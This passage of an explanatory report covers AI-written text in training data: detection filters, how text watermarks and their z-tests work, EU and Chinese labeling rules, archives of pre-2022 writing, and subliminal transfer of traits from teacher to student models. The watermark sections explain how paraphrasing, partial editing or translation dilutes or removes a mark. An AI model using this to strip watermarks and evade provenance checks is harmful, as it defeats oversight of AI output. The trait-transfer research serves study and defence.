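Standard quality filters don't necessarily remove AI text. The rules used for Dolma, an open training corpus, drop lines that don't end in punctuation and reject documents with heavy repetition, few alphabetic words or too many bullet points. None of these rules checks who wrote the text, and fluent AI prose can easily pass them. He and Govindan, who describe the rules, use them to select pages with enough ordinary prose for their detector to judge.

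Developers' descriptions of their training data can also leave unclear how much of it AI wrote. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of about 8.2 trillion tokens from web pages, code, technical material, books and synthetic data. The synthetic data includes new text from the company's own models and from stronger open ones, but AI-written pages in a crawl would presumably count as web text. The developers also updated their English web text to more recent snapshots, which tend to contain more AI writing.

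Developers can't assume that AI-written pages are too obscure to matter. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January, although Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT results.

Developers deliberately add synthetic text to their training data, and in the right proportion it improves their models, so it is hard to justify removing text only because a model wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues also found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect.

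Developers have a stronger reason to consider who wrote a page when they are concerned about variety. By one measure, pages that the detector flagged as AI-written were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were. A filter that grades each page separately can't detect this, because a page may be accurate and well written but nearly the same as thousands of others. Removing pages that have nearly the same meaning would address the problem more directly, without developers needing to know who wrote them.

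Developers who do use authorship can give suspect pages less weight instead of deleting them. For the English-only pages in the earlier table, giving flagged pages a quarter of the normal weight would reduce the AI share from 33% to 19%. Deleting them would reduce it to 13%, but would also remove the human pages that the detector flagged by mistake.

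## Watermarks and provenance records

The detectors in the previous section infer authorship from the text alone. The company that runs a model can make detection easier by watermarking its output or by attaching a record of where the text came from.

### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple watermark. Before the model generates each token, software combines a secret key with the preceding text to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. The split changes from token to token, so no word is always favored.

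Suppose δ is 2 and two words are equally likely, one green and one red. The model then picks the green word 88% of the time instead of 50%. If a red word has a probability of 99% and the alternatives are all green, the model still picks the red word 93% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where several words are plausible.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the split at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the score is

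z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In 200 tokens of unmarked text with γ at one half, about 100 should be green. If 130 are green, the z-score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that unmarked text has a z-score above 4 about three times in 100,000.

The length of text a detector needs depends on how strongly the mark affects it.

| Green share in the marked text | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
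|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 51% | 40,000 |

Except in the first row, about half of the texts of that length would still fall short, so reliable detection takes more.

The false-alarm calculation assumes that each token's color is an independent coin flip. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same word after the same context always has the same color. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the plain z-test gives more false alarms than expected. Counting each combination of context and word only once reduces the problem.

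### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published the SynthID-Text watermark in *Nature* in 2024 and uses it in Gemini. The watermark favors some tokens through a tournament instead of raising their scores. In a one-round tournament, the model draws two candidates from its usual distribution. A function of the watermark's key and the few preceding tokens assigns each possible token a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. Further rounds use new sets of numbers.

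If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two candidates differ half the time. When they differ, the winner has a 75% chance of carrying a 1, compared with 50% when they are identical, so the average over all draws is 0.625, against 0.5 for unmarked text. If one word has a probability of 99%, the average is only 0.505, which leaves almost nothing to detect. Across many contexts, each word is chosen as often as it would be without the watermark, because the key favors "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others.

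DeepMind tested whether users noticed the watermark by serving marked responses to part of Gemini's traffic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked responses. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable when a user changes the temperature or similar settings, as people often do when generating training data.

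Outsiders can't easily verify such watermarks. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested without the key whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked. The published test asks a model to write a given number and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the choice depends on the number in the same way across many prompts. Ten versions of the test found no watermark, although Anthropic states that the model has one.

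In a redesigned test, Fable's preference for one word did vary with the number's last digit, by 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. An open model without any watermark also showed a shift, of 59 points. If repeated questioning can't settle whether a model is marked, a crawler without the key can't realistically tell from one page.

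### Signed metadata

Companies can instead attach a provenance record to a file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record contains a digital fingerprint of the content and information such as which program made an image. The company signs the record with a private key. Unlike a watermark, the record can be read without a secret, and anyone can check the signature with public information. If someone changes the image without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

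A provenance record is weak because it is attached to the file rather than the words. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. Plain text has no place for metadata. A PDF or web page does, but pasting a chatbot's answer into a blog creates a new page without the record. Even when a page has a record, a crawler that extracts only the main text will discard it unless its developers program it to read the metadata first.

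### Labeling rules in force

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment in the Council of the European Union's final text gave systems already on the market until December 2, and that grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

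The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. It generally asks for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, but accepts a watermark alone for plain text. Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, the length in the worked example above. The code acknowledges that these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long text.

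China's labeling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible notices on AI-generated text from many services, and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A crawler can search for the visible notice, but only if the person who publishes the text leaves it in place. Copying the text into a new page usually removes the hidden label.

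California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed from January to August 2, 2026, covers images, video and audio. It does not require marks in text, so it does not help people filter AI-generated text out of a training corpus.

Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's leads in practice to a signal inside the text itself. Crawlers can't yet use this signal generally, because they need each provider's cooperation to read it.

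### Filtering a crawl by watermark

A crawler with access to a detector can extract a page's text, check it against each provider's key, and remove or give less weight to pages that score above a threshold. False alarms are much rarer than with the detectors in the previous section. At a threshold of 4, one key would wrongly flag about 48,000 of the 1.59 billion scorable pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot, if the test behaves as the theory predicts. Twenty keys would wrongly flag about 950,000, or 0.06% of the scorable pages. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts the number to about 460 per key, but watermarked text then has to be 56% longer to be detected.

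The first obstacle is access to detectors. Providers keep their keys secret because a public key would make watermarks easier to remove or forge. The code lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for similar groups and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. Developers who want to clean a training corpus aren't on its list. A provider can already remove its own models' text from its crawl, but not text from competitors' models.

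A checker also currently has to try each provider's system in turn, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. For 20 providers, one snapshot would take about 32 billion checks. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They can do this through a common way of sending queries, a shared detector, or a publicly readable "signpost" that indicates which detector to use. A signpost in the text would help crawlers most, because it would itself show that the text came from an AI system.

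Adoption is incomplete too. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although the legal duty doesn't depend on signing. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch off a watermark added by the sampling software. Text published before the model that generated it had a watermark will never carry one.

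The watermark must also survive editing and mixing with other text. If the key uses the four preceding tokens, each replaced word disturbs the test at five positions. Replacing a random 10% of the words leaves 59% of positions intact (0.9^5). For text that was 65% green, the length needed for an average z of 4 then rises from 178 tokens to about 510. Replacing 30% raises it to about 6,300. If the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens is part of a 2,000-token page that a person otherwise wrote, the whole page has a z of only about 1.3. A detector can scan shorter stretches, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm.

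Translating watermarked text with a tool that doesn't watermark its output replaces all the words and so removes the mark. But a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark even if a person wrote the original, because the model chose every word. As Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out, a press release that a person drafted and Claude cleaned up could be marked too, though light proofreading may leave too few of the model's own choices to detect. A filter that removes all marked text would therefore discard some human reporting and research that a model translated.

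As a rough example of how these losses combine, suppose marked models wrote 70% of the AI text in a crawl, half of that text is long enough and still intact, and the detector catches 90% of that half. The watermark filter would then catch about 32% of all AI text, reducing the AI-written share of a crawl from 33% to about 25%. The Open Pangram classifier would instead reduce it to 13%, but would also delete some human pages. A developer could use both, deleting pages with a strong watermark and giving less weight to pages that only the classifier flags.

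### Whether excluding marked text helps the model

The evidence that detectors can find watermarks is much stronger than the evidence that removing watermarked text improves a model. Xie and Hu list watermark filtering among the proposed countermeasures against model collapse, but accurate detection doesn't show that filtering helps the model. The closest experiments, by Drayson and colleagues and by Myakala and colleagues, used text without watermarks, and only Drayson and colleagues found a benefit.

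A direct test would train one model on the full crawl, one on the crawl without marked text, and one on the crawl with an equal amount of text removed at random. Without the third model, researchers couldn't separate the effect of removing AI text from the effect of having less data. They would need to measure rare knowledge and variety as well as average loss.

According to Anthropic, the watermark is sparser in factual passages and in code, where the model has fewer acceptable choices. A filter that removes watermarked text would therefore mostly catch long, free-form prose and miss many short factual answers, including wrong ones. It may do more to protect variety of style than to keep a student model from learning errors as facts.

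### Traces in the student

A watermark can also be useful after training, because a student that learns from marked text becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity and uses it to test whether one model's output helped train another.

The tester, who needs the watermark key, gives the suspect model watermarked text and checks at each position whether the token it predicts next is green. The tester counts each distinct context only once, because repeats would exaggerate the evidence. The trace can be too faint to detect in one answer, but the tester can keep collecting predictions. If 51% are green when half would be expected by chance, 40,000 distinct predictions give an average z-score of 4.

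When testers had the student's weights, Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked instruction data with a p-value below 10^−5, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked. A model that had never trained on marked text would give such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests, which is about as strong as the evidence from 130 green tokens out of 200. Detection was easier when the watermark was stronger or when marked text made up more of the training data. Without a watermark, it was difficult in the most realistic cases to detect that a student had trained on another model's output.

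The 5% figure comes from fine-tuning on one model's watermarked output. In pretraining on a web crawl, the watermarked text would come from many models with different keys, and any one key might cover a much smaller share. SynthID-Text also favors tokens differently from the green-list design, so the figure doesn't directly apply to it.

For a developer, the test mainly checks the data filter. If a company removes its own models' text from a crawl and the new model still shows the company's watermark, some of that text got through. The test can't identify the documents responsible, and a positive result doesn't mean they did any harm.

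### Lineage tags inside a pipeline

For synthetic data that developers make on purpose, there is no need to detect anything. The pipeline can save a lineage tag with each text, recording how it was made. The European code's optional list of provenance details, which includes the provider, the system, the model version, the time and the type of edit, covers part of what a training pipeline needs. An invented record for one rewritten web page might look like this:

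| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text ID and fingerprint | doc-4471-r2, with a hash of the text | Finding exact copies |
| Generator | Model B, version 3.1 | Removing one model's output |
| Generator's base model | Base B | Checking whether teacher and student are related |
| Prompt and settings | Tutorial prompt 7, temperature 1.0 | Finding the source of a repeated phrase or error |
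| Seed document | Page 4471, human-written, crawled in 2021 | Comparing the rewrite with its source |
| Filter | Judge 2, score 4.3, cutoff 4.0 | Repeating selection with a different judge |
| Generation number | 1 | Limiting repeated training on model output |
| Date created | October 12, 2026 | Finding everything from a faulty run |

Provenance tags let a developer enforce a cap on the share of synthetic data. A developer who has 60 billion real tokens and 40 billion synthetic ones, and wants at most 30% synthetic data, can keep about 25.7 billion of the synthetic tokens. The tags also let the developer choose which ones to keep, for example by dropping later generations first or limiting any one generator to a tenth of the mix.

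Audits work best if the pipeline also keeps tags for rejected texts. A developer can then compare rejection rates by topic, language or dialect to see whether a filter is removing the tails of the distribution. If a verifier turns out to be faulty, the developer can use the tags to find every text it accepted.

Removing a teacher's data is the most demanding use of provenance records. A developer who discovers a harmful trait in Model B after using it as a teacher must remove more than the texts recorded as Model B's output, because other models may have rewritten those texts or trained on them. Finding the rest requires following the seed documents and training sets forward through every later step. Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it, so the developer must also retrain them from a version that predates the data.

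The generation number is the hardest field to fill in. For a model trained in-house, a simple rule is to count human text as 0 and number the model's output one higher than the highest-numbered data in its training set. A model trained on human text and first-generation rewrites would then produce second-generation text. But this rule can give the same number to a model whose training data included one synthetic page and a model trained only on synthetic pages, so the record should also include the synthetic share of the generator's training data. For an outside model, the developer usually knows neither figure and should enter "unknown" instead of 1. Web pages should also be marked "unknown" unless their origin is clear.

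## Archives of human writing and new human contributions

Text written before chatbots needs no watermark and little screening for AI authorship. People often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear test in 1945, the air carried radioactive particles that ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore salvaged older steel, some of it from German warships that their crews sank in 1919.

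Fallout declined after a 1963 treaty ended most nuclear testing in the atmosphere, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes modern stainless steel and titanium that can replace salvaged metal. AI text doesn't decay as fallout does, and its share of the web is still rising. Unlike old steel, which works as well as new steel, old text also lacks everything people have written since.

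### What an early date guarantees

The usual cutoff for archives of human writing is late 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues treat web data collected before 2022 as almost certainly free of AI text, and suggest that data from 2024 may still be clean enough for training. The boundary isn't sharp, because companies were already selling marketing copy written with GPT-3 in 2021, though the amount was tiny by today's standards.

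An early date rules out text from modern chatbots, but it doesn't show that a person wrote the page. The older web already contained search-engine spam, template-generated pages and a lot of machine translation. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in 2024 that web text available in many languages was usually low quality and probably machine-translated, and that such text made up a large part of the web in languages with few online writers. In those languages, an old archive may contain much less human writing than its size suggests.

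The date on which an archive copied a page is more reliable than the date stamp on the page, which Burden and colleagues warn anyone can easily change. If Common Crawl fetched a page in October 2021, that copy contains no later edits. The same page fetched in 2026 may display a 2015 date and still include paragraphs that a model wrote shortly before. A developer who has both copies can treat the passages they share as old and the rest of the newer copy as of unknown origin.

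The printing date of a book shows whether its text predates language models, but scanning the book introduces errors. If a developer uses a language model to correct them, the resulting text is partly synthetic.

### Public archives

Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008, and its old snapshots remain available. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, runs the Wayback Machine, which shows how individual pages looked on past dates. Other collections select text by legal status. Common Corpus and the Common Pile contain public-domain and openly licensed material, and Institutional Books contains public-domain volumes from Harvard's library.

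| Archive | Size | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Over 300 billion pages | Free bulk download | Recent snapshots contain AI text |
| Wayback Machine | About a trillion saved pages by October 2025 | Free to view, but not built for bulk download | Some sites block it |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Free download | Chosen by license, not date |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes from 30 sources | Free download | Chosen by license, not date |
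| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | Free, but the first release barred commercial use | Mostly old books |

Openly licensed text can include model output. The Common Pile, a collection of such text, contains video transcripts produced by a speech-recognition model. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens from the collection performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were released in 2023.

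Leading developers now train on much more text than Institutional Books contains. The entire collection would make up about 3% of the 8.2 trillion tokens in the training set for A.X K2. Public-domain collections also lack most modern nonfiction, because most books published in the United States after 1930 are still under copyright.

### Books bought for scanning

AI companies have started to fill this gap by buying printed books. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Project Panama, whose stated aim was to "destructively scan all the books in the world". According to The Washington Post's *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (2026), which draws on court filings, the company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, often buying them in batches of tens of thousands. Contractors cut off the spines, scanned the pages and discarded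 them.

Evidence about other buyers is more mixed. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book-database company, was offering to source printed books for AI developers and promoting them as free of AI text. ISBNdb withdrew the offer nine days later, according to 404 Media, and called it a test of market interest. It said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. The advertisement is evidence that the company expected demand, but not that it made any sales.

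404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* provides better evidence, from a tracking device that a bookseller hid in an order of about 1,000 books. The device ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where employees described cutting and scanning books. Amazon told GeekWire only that it buys books to develop and improve its products and services, and did not confirm that it trains models on them. Publishers Weekly's *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies* (2026) quotes a letter in which Ingram, a large distributor, told publishers that AI companies were increasingly buying print books wholesale to scan. Nobody has a reliable total for such purchases. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) concluded that AI companies might well be behind many of the bulk orders, but couldn't establish how many.

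*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026) describes a request from a company called 2077AI for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. 2077AI never explained the request, but these are among the newest specialist books that are certain to predate ChatGPT, which may be why it wanted them. Booksellers told 404 Media that bulk orders left out books too old to have an ISBN, the identifying number that publishers adopted around 1970. Many books published between 1930 and 1970 may therefore be missing from both the public-domain collections and the new scans.

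In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's scanning of purchased books was fair use under US copyright law. He based this partly on the digital copy having replaced the printed one and on the lack of evidence that the company had shared it with outsiders, according to a passage quoted by TechSpot. A company that relies on this reasoning has a motive to destroy the book and keep the scan to itself, so the next company has to buy and cut up another copy.

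Booksellers worry about irreplaceable volumes. Anthropic told Fortune that none of its programs acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. If buyers work from lists of ISBNs, 18th-century editions are fairly safe because they don't have ISBNs. The greater risk is then to recent books with small print runs, such as local histories, which have ISBNs but may survive in only a few copies.

### What a frozen archive lacks

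An archive that ends in 2022 has no later events, discoveries, slang or software. A developer can't correct this by adding a little new text to a large archive, because the model also learns outdated facts from the old text. Suppose a programming library renamed a function in 2024. If 1,000 archived examples use the old name and 50 new ones use the current name, a model that copies these frequencies will write the old name about 95% of the time, and even more often if the archive grows to include more old examples.

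In *TiC-LM* (2025), Apple researchers and their colleagues used 114 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 to compare models retrained from scratch with models updated in stages as each snapshot arrived. Updating worked about as well on held-out web text and took 2.6 times less computation, provided that each stage also repeated a fixed share of older data. Without this repetition, the models forgot what they had learned from earlier pages. Repeating old text mattered less in some specialized fields, so the best balance of old and new text depends on the subject.

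*TiC-LM* tests how models cope with the passage of time, not with AI text. The closest evidence on AI text comes from the Hugging Face team that built FineWeb, a web corpus, in 2024 and trained small models separately on each of 96 snapshots. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in snapshots from 2023 onward, but models trained on those snapshots scored at least as well as models trained on earlier ones. However, other features of the crawl changed between snapshots, and the AI share was lower then than it is now. The scores were also averages on standard benchmarks, which are a poor measure of rare knowledge. A better test would compare old and new pages on the same subjects from the same sites.

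Even a modest amount of AI text can make a source unsuitable for measuring how people use words, though a language model can still learn useful things from it. The wordfreq database records word frequencies in more than 40 languages, with data up to about 2021. In September 2024 its developer, Robyn Speer, announced that it would no longer be updated, because generative AI had polluted the sources and nobody had reliable information about how people used language after 2021. Spam had always been present, but it was manageable and often recognizable. Fluent AI text was harder to exclude, and it had inflated the frequency of words such as "delve". Speer also objected that Twitter and Reddit, once free sources of informal language, had become closed or expensive.

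### Licensing and commissioning new text

Developers can buy recent writing from the people and companies that publish it. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google's agreement with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The publisher may also know who wrote the text. But forum posts can include text that users generated with a chatbot, so a contract needs terms on AI use as well as price.

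Prices for training data are hard to set. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that when a model trains on billions of inputs, the marginal value of any one of them may be extremely small, even if the work is valuable elsewhere. But Fagan (2026) explains in *Training Data Governance* that AI summaries in search results reduce visits to the sites they summarize, which cuts those sites' income and leads them to add paywalls and restrictions. License fees could replace some of this income, but mainly for publishers large enough to negotiate.

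Commissioning text from scratch costs far more. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated that paying people to write the training data for 64 language models, even at low wages, would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would cost roughly $45 million to commission from writers who produce 500 words an hour and earn $30 an hour. Buying and scanning 10,000 used books of 100,000 tokens each, at $20 a book, would provide the same amount of text for about $200,000.

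Developers therefore commission text mainly for fine-tuning, where a few thousand good examples can be enough. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly dataset, for instance. (Paying experts to correct a model's output is a different use of their time.)

Paid writers may use chatbots too. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarization task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the problem. Newer models are better and easier to use, so workers are probably more tempted to use them. Recording drafts as people write would provide better evidence of authorship but would give them somewhat less privacy.

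### Conversations and public forums

Chatbot companies also receive new human text from their own users, who mention recent events and paste in current code. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Commercial providers generally rely on privacy settings for consent. Chatbot conversations are a poor substitute for articles or books, because the model writes much of the text and people write differently when they are giving instructions. A user's consent also doesn't cover a colleague whose e-mail they paste in.

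People now post less on some public forums, where anyone can read the questions and answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the activity with that on Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Experienced users also posted less, so the decline wasn't limited to beginners' questions. Users of a new software library may now solve their problems in private chats that never enter a public archive.

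Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022, and since August 2025 English Wikipedia has let administrators quickly delete pages that are obviously unreviewed AI output. Such rules can keep a site useful as a source of human text after the cutoff, but only to the extent that moderators can recognize AI text. They miss careful uses of it more often than careless ones.

Stronger property rights may not bring contributors back. In an economic model, Shahshahani (2026) finds that strict individual rights still give people too little reason to create, partly because different creators' work overlaps and AI companies have market power. If ten writers cover the same event, a company doesn't need any particular one, so each has little bargaining power. The model also includes an "originality penalty", in which AI developers' preference for representative data rewards writers for producing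 what is already typical. Such a market would pay least for the rare material that archives are meant to protect.

### A right of access to old data

In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest, Burden and colleagues propose that holders of large uncontaminated datasets share them. Anyone who could show a need, particularly a new company, could apply for access and would pay a price based on reasonable costs. A "data trustee", perhaps an international organization, would store the surviving data from before 2022 and add newer data that it could verify. Commercial users would pay royalties into a fund, part of which would go to the main contributors, while noncommercial researchers might pay nothing.

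They also want large AI platforms to let competitors offer models to the platforms' users. Ratings from millions of users improve a model, and a newcomer can't collect them without a product that already attracts users.

European competition law currently gives companies seeking access to data only limited help. They generally have to prove that the holder dominates a market, that its refusal is abusive and that nothing justifies the refusal. Such cases take years, and startups that depend on investors rarely want to spend that time suing a large company. Germany introduced a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has yet to prove effective.

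Commentators disagree about whether newcomers need such a right. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that the right kind of data matters more than vast amounts of user data, and that existing US antitrust law can deal with exclusion if it occurs. But Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that a company's own, licensed and public data reinforce one another across markets, so looking at each source separately understates the company's advantage. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) adds that one exclusive contract can tie up decades of news reporting.

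The case for compulsory access is weakest for ordinary web pages, since anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots. It is stronger for private data such as e-mail, messages and stored documents, which only the large platforms hold. But people least expect a company to pass on these data. The proposal partly addresses this through federated learning, in which the data stay with the holder and the newcomer's model trains there. This avoids handing over copies, but a model can memorize private passages and later reproduce them.

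Copyright raises a similar difficulty for scanned books. Judge Alsup's ruling covered copies that stayed inside the company that bought the books. Requiring companies to share their scans would go beyond the ruling, so legislators would probably need to create a new exception or a system of paid licenses.

A central store would also attract attackers. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a breach could expose enormous amounts of personal data, and that someone could deliberately contaminate the archive. Keeping independent copies and publishing a digital fingerprint of each file would make tampering easier to detect, but each extra copy of private data would increase the risk of a leak.

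## Using different teachers and base models to block inherited traits

Because new human writing is expensive, developers get much of their training data from teacher models, which exposes students to subliminal learning. The usual advice is to choose a teacher that doesn't share the student's base model. This advice follows from the experiments by Cloud and colleagues that discovered the effect, but research from 2026 only partly supports it.

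### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, either through an instruction such as "you love owls" or through fine-tuning. The teacher then generated unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, code or worked reasoning. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. Students tended to acquire the trait if they shared the teacher's base model, but not if their starting weights were independent of the teacher's.

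Tang, Anand and Paulo measured the effect in Pythia-160M, a small open model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They trained students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control students on numbers generated by the model without that preference. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any control student. The median increase among that 97% was 35 percentage points.

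Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on a teacher's output can't move a student with the same starting weights away from the teacher. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a simple form of the argument. Suppose the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small step toward matching them changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, whose overlap with the teacher's own change is

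Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖².

If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. Suppose the numbers a model writes depend on the sum of two weights, and its preference for owls depends on the first weight alone. If training the trait into the teacher raised these weights by 3 and 1, a student that learns to match the teacher's numbers will raise each weight by 2, so its preference for owls also rises. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers might depend on weights that don't affect its preference for owls. Filtering by meaning fails because the signal consists of small differences in which numbers the teacher picks, and none of those numbers refers to an owl.

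### Removing the statistical signs

A developer could instead look for the differences themselves, such as a digit that the teacher uses too often. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tried this by forbidding teachers to write the overused characters. They tested two models with 16 traits and six formats, and found an overused character in 131 of the 192 combinations. Banning it led the teacher to overuse another in 102 of those 131. Bans could also make the trait more obvious. After a ban on all digits, a teacher prompted to love snails wrote "Snail" over and over. After a ban on the name it wrote "snai", and after a ban on the first three letters it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

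Even so, bans can reduce how much of a trait a student learns. In a comparison of teachers that preferred ravens and snails, the widest ban left 81% of the difference in the teachers' character frequencies but cut the measured transfer to a quarter. Equalizing the average size of the numbers had no effect. Kim and Choi also located the small circuit in the teacher that writes the trait into its output. Overriding that circuit halved the transfer to a student, while overriding the same number of random components made no detectable difference. However, a developer has to know the trait to find the circuit.

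Shuffling the numbers isn't a dependable defense either. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the teacher's overall number frequencies. This left 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open model family. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling removed most of the effect, so how much of the signal lies in the number frequencies seems to depend on the model.

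### Choosing an unrelated teacher

If the signal depends on shared weights, a developer can block it by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. A model's name is a poor guide to its base. Some of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for instance, are built on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama, so a Qwen student taught by one of the Qwen-based models would be learning from a related model. Even researchers who need unrelated models can be misled. Tang and colleagues had to train their own after finding that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different random starting weights, had started from the same ones.

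A developer can check whether an open teacher and student share a base model by comparing their weights, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If either model is closed, the developer has to rely on the provider for this information, and should treat an unknown base as possibly shared. The lineage tags in a synthetic-data pipeline can record the result.

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. The middle column of the table gives the share of students that became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

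| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
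| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using an unrelated teacher greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. Between Pythia and OLMo, the largest increase was 19 points, and chance would rarely have put more than about 4% of students above every control. Between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, one student gained 61 points. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may transfer less.

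Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, offer a partial explanation for the drop. They found that the numbers that shift a preference differ between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, so numbers that affect one model are mostly noise to another.

Using a teacher with a different base model gives much less protection in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base did. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities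 included the word "bear" as a possible next token. In one test, with a smaller Pythia model teaching a larger one, almost none of the preference transferred once the researchers removed animal names from those probabilities. Training only on the teacher's text avoids this direct route.

Removing a name from the probabilities doesn't always stop students from inheriting a preference for it. When Madl removed a company's name from the training loss, students' average probability of giving that name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting level. The preference passed through related words, which separately trained models arrange in similar ways, and using a different base model didn't block it in these tests.

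### Hidden effects that cross model families

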